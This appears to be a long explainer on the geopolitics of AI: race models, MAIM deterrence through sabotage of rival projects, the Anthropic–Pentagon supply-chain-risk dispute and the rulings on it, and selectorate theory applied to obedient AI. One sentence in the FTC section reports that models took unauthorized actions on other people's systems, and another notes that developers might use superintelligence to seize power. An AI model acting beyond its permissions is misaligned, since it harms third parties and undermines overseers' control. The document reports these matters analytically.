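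Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, praised Mearsheimer's theory but found its pessimism not fully justified, partly because it neglects much of what states do besides compete for power. Seeking dominance can also make a state less safe. Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany both provoked coalitions that destroyed them. The theory also doesn't imply that great powers will fight soon. In a 2025 article, Mearsheimer himself described war between today's great powers as especially unlikely. Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) responded to that article in *Correspondence*.

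### Is war dying out?

Established democracies have almost never fought each other. Jackson and Morelli suggest this may be because voters and legislatures keep democratic leaders from gaining too much by war. Sceptics reply that there were few democracies before 1945, and that afterwards many were allies against the Soviet Union. Democracies have often fought other kinds of states, so this pattern gives little reason to expect peace between the United States and China.

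The great powers have not fought a general war since 1945, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s. Nuclear weapons are one likely reason. If war does 100 in damage to each side instead of 10 in the example above, B expects to end up 60 worse off by attacking today, so it would rather accept decline, even if A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.9.

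The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence, including war between great powers, has declined over the long term, and credited trade, democracy and changing values among other causes. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force when they had the opportunity and found no steady decline, although the rate fell after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into enormous ones.

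Part of the disagreement is about how much a long peace proves. If the chance of a general war between great powers were 2 percent a year, the world would still have had about a one-in-five chance of avoiding one in the 81 years since 1945. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the postwar peace would have to last at least another century before anyone could confidently distinguish it from luck.

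Smaller wars have become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counted 61 conflicts in 2024 that involved at least one government and killed at least 25 people in battle that year, the most in records that go back to 1946. Eleven of them killed at least 1,000. Battle deaths as a share of the world's population were still far below their level during the Korean War. Both sides can therefore cite the Uppsala data, depending on whether they count wars or deaths.

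### A model of the AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (perfect safety). Care slows a team down, so its progress is its skill minus its care. The team that gets furthest builds the AI, and the probability that the AI is safe equals that team's level of care.

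The chance of disaster depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.2 in skill, and each team values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own. The leader can choose a care level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The other team could win by cutting its own care to just under 0.2, but that would be worth slightly less than 0.2, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. If each team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster, the other team loses nothing by undercutting the leader. The leader then can't choose more care than its lead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

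Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the leader's advantage. Information about rivals' progress can also make it more dangerous, since a team that knows the race is close will cut safety precautions to stay ahead. The table shows the chance of disaster when the teams are bitter enemies and each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows anyone's skill, even its own | Every team knows everyone's skill |
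| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that care always slows a team down, but AI companies sometimes find that safety work improves their products. It also assumes one decisive winner and leaves out any agreement between the teams. People may also behave differently from the teams in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) asked people to choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A team with a comfortable lead may therefore take fewer risks than the team behind it.

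The finding about information does not necessarily count against arms control, which relies on inspections. States use inspections to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and the model includes no agreement. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests focusing inspections on advanced chips, which few companies make and which fill large, visible data centres. He acknowledges that inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing who controls them, what they are computing or how good the algorithms are.

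### Is racing the best choice?

People who argue for racing usually treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) reports that the United States and China could face this choice. Suppose a state gets 100 for winning alone and 0 for losing, while each state gets 50 if both develop AI carefully and 40 if both race. Racing is the better choice against a careful rival (100 instead of 50) and against a racing one (40 instead of 0).

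A shared danger can change a state's best choice. Suppose that any race carries a 60 percent risk of an AI disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. Racing alone is now worth only 40, so a state that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because an expected 16 is better than 0. Political scientists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which both sides want the same outcome but may not trust each other enough to reach it.

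Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a state's own interest, because it increases several dangers and makes the opponent more likely to race. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely a disaster is. With these numbers, a government that put the risk at 20 percent would still race against a careful rival, since racing would be worth 80 to it.

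### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that threats can restrain an AI race between states that don't trust each other. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first with secret cyberattacks on its training runs and ultimately with strikes on its data centres. Rivals would have reason to act because they would be in danger whether the state kept control of its AI or lost it.

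In the bargaining example, B attacks because it can't otherwise stop A from growing stronger. If B could easily and reliably sabotage any project that would raise A's chance of winning, it wouldn't need a war. A would know this and might not start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this position. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

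Critics doubt that threats to attack AI projects would deter states from racing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project on the verge of a breakthrough may look much like one that isn't. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that seems harmless. *Against racing to AGI* adds that states can harden their projects against sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on threats to fire missiles at a nuclear power's data centres, and such threats are hard to believe.

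Some historical evidence supports the critics. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so leaders might take the same risk again if they saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. MAIM could also fail by prompting a needless attack, if a state mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance.

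### Could a lead in AI make deals fail?

By Fearon's logic, a lead in AI would be a reason for war if it were likely to cause a large and sudden shift in power, the rival saw the shift coming, and the leader couldn't credibly promise not to exploit it. Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a small lead could become a huge one before diplomats began negotiating. The leader could promise to share the benefits, but it could break that promise once it had overwhelming power.

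The shift would also have to be large enough to outweigh the costs of a nuclear war. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a nearly perfect missile defence, leaving a rival unable to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those aided by superintelligence. New technology also has to be procured and produced before it changes what an army can do.

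Recent leads in AI have not lasted long either. Moonshot, for example, caught up with the best American models on key benchmarks. Spying may shorten leads further. If rivals keep catching up, the weaker side can wait. This argument assumes future leads will resemble past ones, which may not be true if AI takes over most AI research.

Misjudgement may be the greater danger for now. A government can count a rival's missiles but has no comparable way to measure its AI capabilities, which even developers measure poorly. Two states could each believe they were ahead, or one could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Uncertainty about AI capabilities also makes a deliberate preventive war less likely, because few leaders would start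 one over a breakthrough they regarded as science fiction.

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. That could happen even without superintelligence, because control of the chip supply is already valuable.

### What the United States and China are doing

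American leaders often talk about AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. In September 2026 the New York Times quoted President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

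US policy on chips is harder to reconcile with a race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its main rival the means to get there. Nvidia's lobbying is the simpler explanation for the sales, though Fearon's theory also offers a strategic one, since a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength.

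Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying behind this story. Other industries and armed services have exaggerated foreign threats when they stood to gain from the response.

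China's public restraint is weak evidence of what it is doing in private. A country that is behind has good reason to hide an attempt to catch up, especially if its rival might tighten export controls in response. But if the United States races because it wrongly believes China is racing, it could lead China to start. If China concluded that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage, it would have much the same reason to race that American officials give now.

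The United States and China have agreed on one limit on AI. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because neither leader had much to gain from giving that decision to a machine. A limit on training the most capable models would be much harder to negotiate, because the United States would have to give up part of its lead and China would have to believe that the United States had done so.

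## Who has the upper hand over advanced AI, companies or governments?

The United States and China both rely on companies to build the AI they are competing over. The US government can seriously damage any one of these companies, but it can't easily manage without any of them, and judges sometimes stop it from using its full powers. Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far each could go in a dispute that became public in early 2026 and is still in the courts.

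### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. It let military users do things ordinary customers couldn't, such as offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

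Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the negotiations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put a similar term in every AI contract.

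Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because nobody wrote the surveillance laws with AI in mind. American agencies can, for example, buy people's location data from brokers without a warrant. A model could turn that data, which is too much for officials to read, into profiles of millions of people. Amodei also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

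The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

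Both positions are reasonable. Few people would want an aircraft maker to choose an air force's targets, but suppliers often set conditions on what they sell, and a customer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If he had simply switched to one of them, the dispute would have been an ordinary failed negotiation.

### The supply-chain-risk label

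On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products might compromise government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

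Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving those that needed to phase it out up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI said it had secured "safety theater".

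Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract. Spread over two years, it was worth $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on commercial dealings was far more dangerous, because Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also sell cloud services to the military. If they had followed Hegseth's announcement exactly, Anthropic would have struggled to train or run its models.

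Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review decisions under one of the laws. Later that month, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label, after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

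| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2–1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the label | Procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Whom it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
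| Hearing Anthropic only afterwards | Unconstitutional, since nothing was urgent | Acceptable, since the Pentagon had to move quickly |
| Result | Label and wider bans struck down | Label stays |

Much of the difference comes from the laws. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company with good intentions could therefore meet that definition if it shaped its product in a way that might stop it from working when the military needed it.

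The judges also saw Anthropic's technical power differently. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on military systems, so only a contract enforced the two restrictions. The majority answered that the Pentagon will need newer versions, and that Anthropic decides how to train each one. Both descriptions are accurate, because the Pentagon controlled the copy it had but not how Anthropic would train the next one.

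The military can test a new version of a model before using it. But Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, and Claude's built-in limits had already stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem with the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Opacity is a fair concern, but it applies to every developer's models. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

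The two courts' disagreement over free speech doesn't come from differences in the laws they applied. Lin thought the government's behaviour revealed its motive. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both restrictions already in its terms. The main memo justifying the label described the company's conduct in the press as "hostile". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's powerful cybersecurity model, which officials who feared sabotage would probably not have done. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon's account. Katsas wrote that the president and secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

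Lin was also reviewing broader measures than the D.C. Circuit was. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude, and a refused contract term can explain why it would. But that refusal doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why a military caterer couldn't buy a subscription. Her order is most convincing on these wider bans, which the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to impose.

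Politics may have played a part, though the judges did not divide neatly by party. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, but a Republican president also appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. She argued that "manipulate" should mean deception because it appears beside words such as "sabotage" in the 2018 law, and that Anthropic had been open about its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Every developer trains limits into its models, so the majority's reading could let the Pentagon use the label against any of them.

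### What has happened since

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Lin's earlier injunction is also unresolved. It had been before another appeals court since April, according to the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), which technology industry groups filed in the D.C. Circuit.

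The Pentagon planned to move its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts to rule. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked switch to other companies' models, some of them tuned for military use. Anthropic may not get the work back even if it wins in court.

Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It still sold shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic showed it could refuse the Pentagon and survive, although Lin protected it from the most dangerous ban for most of that time. Its refusal kept Claude out of two uses, but whether other companies' AI is kept out of them depends on those companies' contracts and the law.

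### What governments can do to AI companies

A government can do more to a developer than stop buying its products. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models faced export limits in June 2026, which the Commerce Department lifted on June 30 after reviewing the danger to national security (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The concern was cybersecurity (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). Many people would want a government to be able to stop the spread of a model that could help criminals hack hospitals. But an official could use the same power against a company that had merely annoyed the president, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference if the evidence were secret.

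Emergency production powers are less certain to work. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to provide a model without its usual limits. The government could argue that it was ordering a product Anthropic already made, and Anthropic could reply that a Claude trained to accept every lawful order would be a different product. Even if the government clearly won in court, it would still rely on the company's researchers to do the work well.

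Investigations can put pressure on a company even if they end without a penalty. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

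The FTC has good reason to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have disclosed incidents in which their models took unauthorized actions on other people's systems, and a company that exaggerates its safeguards may be deceiving its customers. But the FTC's motives are also open to suspicion, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025, which brought it closer to the White House. OpenAI's inclusion makes revenge on Anthropic a less likely explanation. Whether the FTC asks for remedies that match the harms it finds, or for concessions on something else, will be better evidence of its motives.

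A government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 percent of the struggling chipmaker Intel for roughly $9 billion, most of it grants that Intel was already due to receive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A tenth of Anthropic at its listing price would cost $150 billion, and the founders could still outvote the government with their special share. A stake would also give the government a financial interest in the company's growth, which could make it a worse regulator.

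### What companies can do in return

Companies' main advantage is that they build something governments want and can't build themselves. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares about $3.3 billion in US federal spending on non-military AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024. Officials also depend on developers for information about what the models can do, which can lead to regulatory capture.

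The government's dependence on Anthropic's models protected the company in 2026. The military was using Claude to support operations in Iran when Hegseth applied the label, and he gave himself six months to replace Claude. By April, senior White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Anthropic was protected because the government couldn't easily get a comparable model elsewhere, so that protection would probably end if a rival caught up.

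Hegseth's position was strong because he had alternatives. The Pentagon had signed up four developers in 2025, and when one refused its terms, another was ready to sign. If all four had insisted on the same two restrictions, he would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to force a company to comply. But each company has a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, since the one that signs gets the contracts. An open agreement among competitors to refuse might also raise antitrust problems.

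Employees at different companies can sometimes hold a common position when their employers don't. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit while OpenAI was taking on Pentagon work. Top researchers are scarce, so their employers have to consider what would make them leave. But this pressure weakens when staff get used to military contracts, as Google's did after 2018, and it could weaken further if AI takes over more of their work.

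A company can also withdraw its services from a government. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian revealed that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. One company's refusal can expose a practice and make it more expensive, but it seldom ends it if competitors sell the same thing.

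### How China's government controls developers

The state has more power over technology companies in China. Segal writes that the interests of these companies and the government don't always coincide, but there is little question that the Chinese Communist Party is in command. It sets long-term goals and steers private effort towards them, partly through military-civil fusion, a policy that moves useful civilian technology to the armed forces.

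| Lever | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to release a model | No general licence, though Washington has used export controls | Public chatbots need a security assessment and registration |
| Ownership | Occasional stakes, such as in Intel | Small "golden shares" with special rights, including 1 percent of a key ByteDance unit |
| Influence inside the company | Mostly through contracts and personal contacts | Party committees in most large companies |
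| Staff | Generally free to travel and change employer | Officials have told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 |
| Help with spying | Agencies usually need a legal order, which companies can challenge | A 2017 law requires organizations to assist intelligence work |

The biggest difference may be what a company can do after an official turns against it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Days later they halted the stock market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. Ma was not seen in public for almost three months. Amodei also criticized his government, and it tried to punish his company, but he took the government to court, won one of two cases and listed his company the same year.

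Even in China, the government has limited power over technology companies. The crackdown that began with Ant cut the market value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion, and the government later eased it as growth slowed. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ant's founder, Jack Ma, to a meeting of business leaders, alongside the founder of DeepSeek. The government also can't ensure that the technical work it encourages will succeed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from China's Huawei. The training kept failing, and the company went back to Nvidia's chips.

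Segal considers this stable relationship one of China's advantages in AI. It might lead to fewer damaging public fights, but it is stable partly because no one can refuse the party. A Chinese developer that objected to mass surveillance would have no independent court to protect it. Party control can prevent some harms by companies while leaving the public more exposed to harm by the state.

### Countries without a frontier developer

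Most governments have no frontier developer to command. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, China had 15 percent, and all other countries had the remaining 10 percent. Countries such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to gain influence through energy, chips, data centres or skilled people. Segal doubts that many can achieve real independence if the leading models keep needing enormous computing power.

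These governments can still set conditions for companies that operate in their markets. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices and age checks. The European Union can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. At the rate Anthropic was earning in late 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, far more than its Pentagon contract was worth. But such threats work best for governments with large markets, since a company might leave a small one.

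A few countries also control something AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. This gives the Netherlands some leverage, which it has used largely at Washington's request, by restricting sales to China. The June export limits also showed foreign customers that the US government can cut them off from an American model. Open-weight models give those customers a fallback that nobody can withdraw, though these models are some months behind.

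### Do companies rival states?

Segal thinks the power of technology companies is becoming comparable, in some respects, to that of countries. He quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who argues that they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. These companies could set technical standards before any regulator does, or cut a weaker state off from models and computing power in a dispute over tax. The threat of a cutoff could be very effective against a small country that runs its hospitals and tax office on a foreign company's AI.

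The comparison is much weaker for the state where a company is based. Companies have no police or courts, and they depend on governments to enforce their contracts, protect their secrets and let them build power plants. Data centres are also hard to move. When the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, the company's best defence was to ask a branch of the same government for help. Spending figures can mislead because a company that spends $100 billion on chips gains nothing like the coercive power of an army with that budget. Superintelligence might change this, since Segal suggests that developers who achieved it could use it to seize power.

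Most states clearly cannot take over a frontier AI developer whenever they choose, because the company, its staff and its data centres are in other countries. In the United States, the government's power to do so depends on the law. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. With Congress's support, a president could probably take control of a frontier developer.

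A government that owned an AI company could use or misuse its current model, but ownership would not guarantee that the company stayed at the frontier. To build the next model, the government would need researchers, many of whom could earn fortunes elsewhere. OpenAI's employees brought Sam Altman back by threatening to leave, and researchers could make the same threat to a government unless it forbade them to resign or no longer needed them.

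The US government therefore has the upper hand over any single developer, at least when the courts allow it to act. It has less power over the industry as a whole, because it can replace one supplier quickly but could not replace five. China's government has more power over both individual developers and the industry, and most other governments have little power over either.

### When companies and governments want the same thing

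Companies and governments can check each other only when they disagree. The Commerce Department restrained Anthropic over a model the department thought was dangerous, and Anthropic refused to allow a Pentagon use that the company thought was dangerous. Each could say no because it could withstand the consequences, and both had to explain their decisions to judges. Without the lawsuit, the public would not have seen the emails in which Amodei and Michael argued about surveillance.

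More often the interests of companies and governments overlap, because developers want customers and light regulation, and the government wants capable AI before its rivals have it. Both then have less reason to reveal what they are doing. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain to describe close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

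The national interest is also an argument for lighter rules. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to shield developers from state AI laws and protect their use of copyrighted material for training, citing competition with China as a reason for both. The administration's plan that July, titled *Winning the Race*, recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. The shared language doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the policy, since Trump's advisers already disliked regulation. Segal, who does not sell AI, also thinks rules that support innovation help keep the United States ahead.

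A national security argument against an AI rule should depend on what that rule would do. A ban on training large models could clearly make the United States lose its lead. A duty to report serious incidents within days would cost a company with billions in revenue almost nothing, and could alert the government to a stolen or malfunctioning model. If a company cites China as its reason for opposing both, it is more likely opposing the reporting duty for its own convenience, but a government eager to beat China may not question the company's reason.

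People whom the military might watch took no part in the negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic represented their interests, but it could have stopped doing so in the next contract, and OpenAI was free to agree to different terms. Congress could decide whether the military may use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk or to kill without human approval. Unlike one company's terms of service, a law would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary.

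## What could a company or a state do with AI that obeys it?

Rulers and chief executives who want to do something harmful have usually needed other people to carry it out, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees would weaken this restraint.

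### Why rulers share anything

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues explain this dependence with a general theory, called selectorate theory, in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. They assume that leaders want above all to stay in power. To do so, a leader has to keep the support of a winning coalition, the people whose backing is essential. The coalition is drawn from the selectorate, the larger group with some say in choosing the leader. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, gives the example of a directly elected president, whose selectorate is nearly all adults and whose winning coalition is half of them. A military junta may need only a small group of officers.

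The size of the coalition affects how a ruler spends money. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on either cash gifts to supporters or a health service worth $500 to every citizen. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters can give them $100,000 each, which they will prefer to the health service. If the ruler needs a million supporters, the cash comes to only $100 each, so the health service is the better way to keep them loyal. With these numbers, even a selfish ruler would choose the health service once the coalition grew beyond 200,000 people.

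Supporters can defect to a rival who offers them more, but the rival can't credibly promise to keep them on after taking power. In the theory, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. That chance is one in two under an elected president, but one in 10,000 if a ruler draws 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 10 million. Members of a small coalition therefore have a lot to lose by defecting, so they will put up with a ruler who keeps much of the money.

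People outside the coalition can still threaten to revolt. A ruler can respond by giving them more, or by restricting the press and public meetings to make it harder for them to organize. Such restrictions also make the economy less productive, so the ruler's choice depends on where the government gets its money. If a crackdown cut tax revenue by 30 percent, a government funded entirely by taxes would lose 30 percent of its income, but one that got nine-tenths of its income from oil and the rest from taxes would lose only 3 percent. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) reports that governments with oil, mineral or foreign aid money tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while governments without such money tended to provide more public goods and democratize.

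### What happened in countries with oil

Research on the resource curse mostly supports the idea that rulers who don't depend on their people's taxes are harder to remove. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) observes that no dictatorship with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy since 1960. A meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil was bad for democracy. Oil seems mainly to keep existing dictatorships in power. The evidence that it brings down democracies is much weaker, and most other minerals don't seem to have the same effect.

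The link between oil and dictatorship could be a coincidence, since many oil states might have been dictatorships anyway. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past, using records back to 1800, and found that the link disappeared or even reversed. Ross and a colleague replied that oil began to help dictators stay in power only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries and started collecting profits that foreign companies had taken. When they allowed oil's effect to differ before and after 1980, the link reappeared in Haber and Menaldo's own data. If they are right, whether a ruler gets the oil money matters more than whether the country has oil.

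Researchers still disagree about how oil money protects rulers. One theory is that people who pay little tax demand less from their government. Ross describes a field experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora in which people monitored officials more closely after a treatment focused on taxation, but not after one focused on windfall income.

Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers with oil provide welfare when an organized mass movement threatens to overthrow them, as one did in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. In Eibl and Hertog's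 main comparison of oil-rich countries, those that faced a threat from a mass movement had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years.

On this account, Oman's rulers provided clinics and schools partly because they had reason to fear their people. Oil money can replace taxpayers but not the soldiers a ruler needs to put down a revolt, while AI could in principle replace both.

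### The intelligence curse

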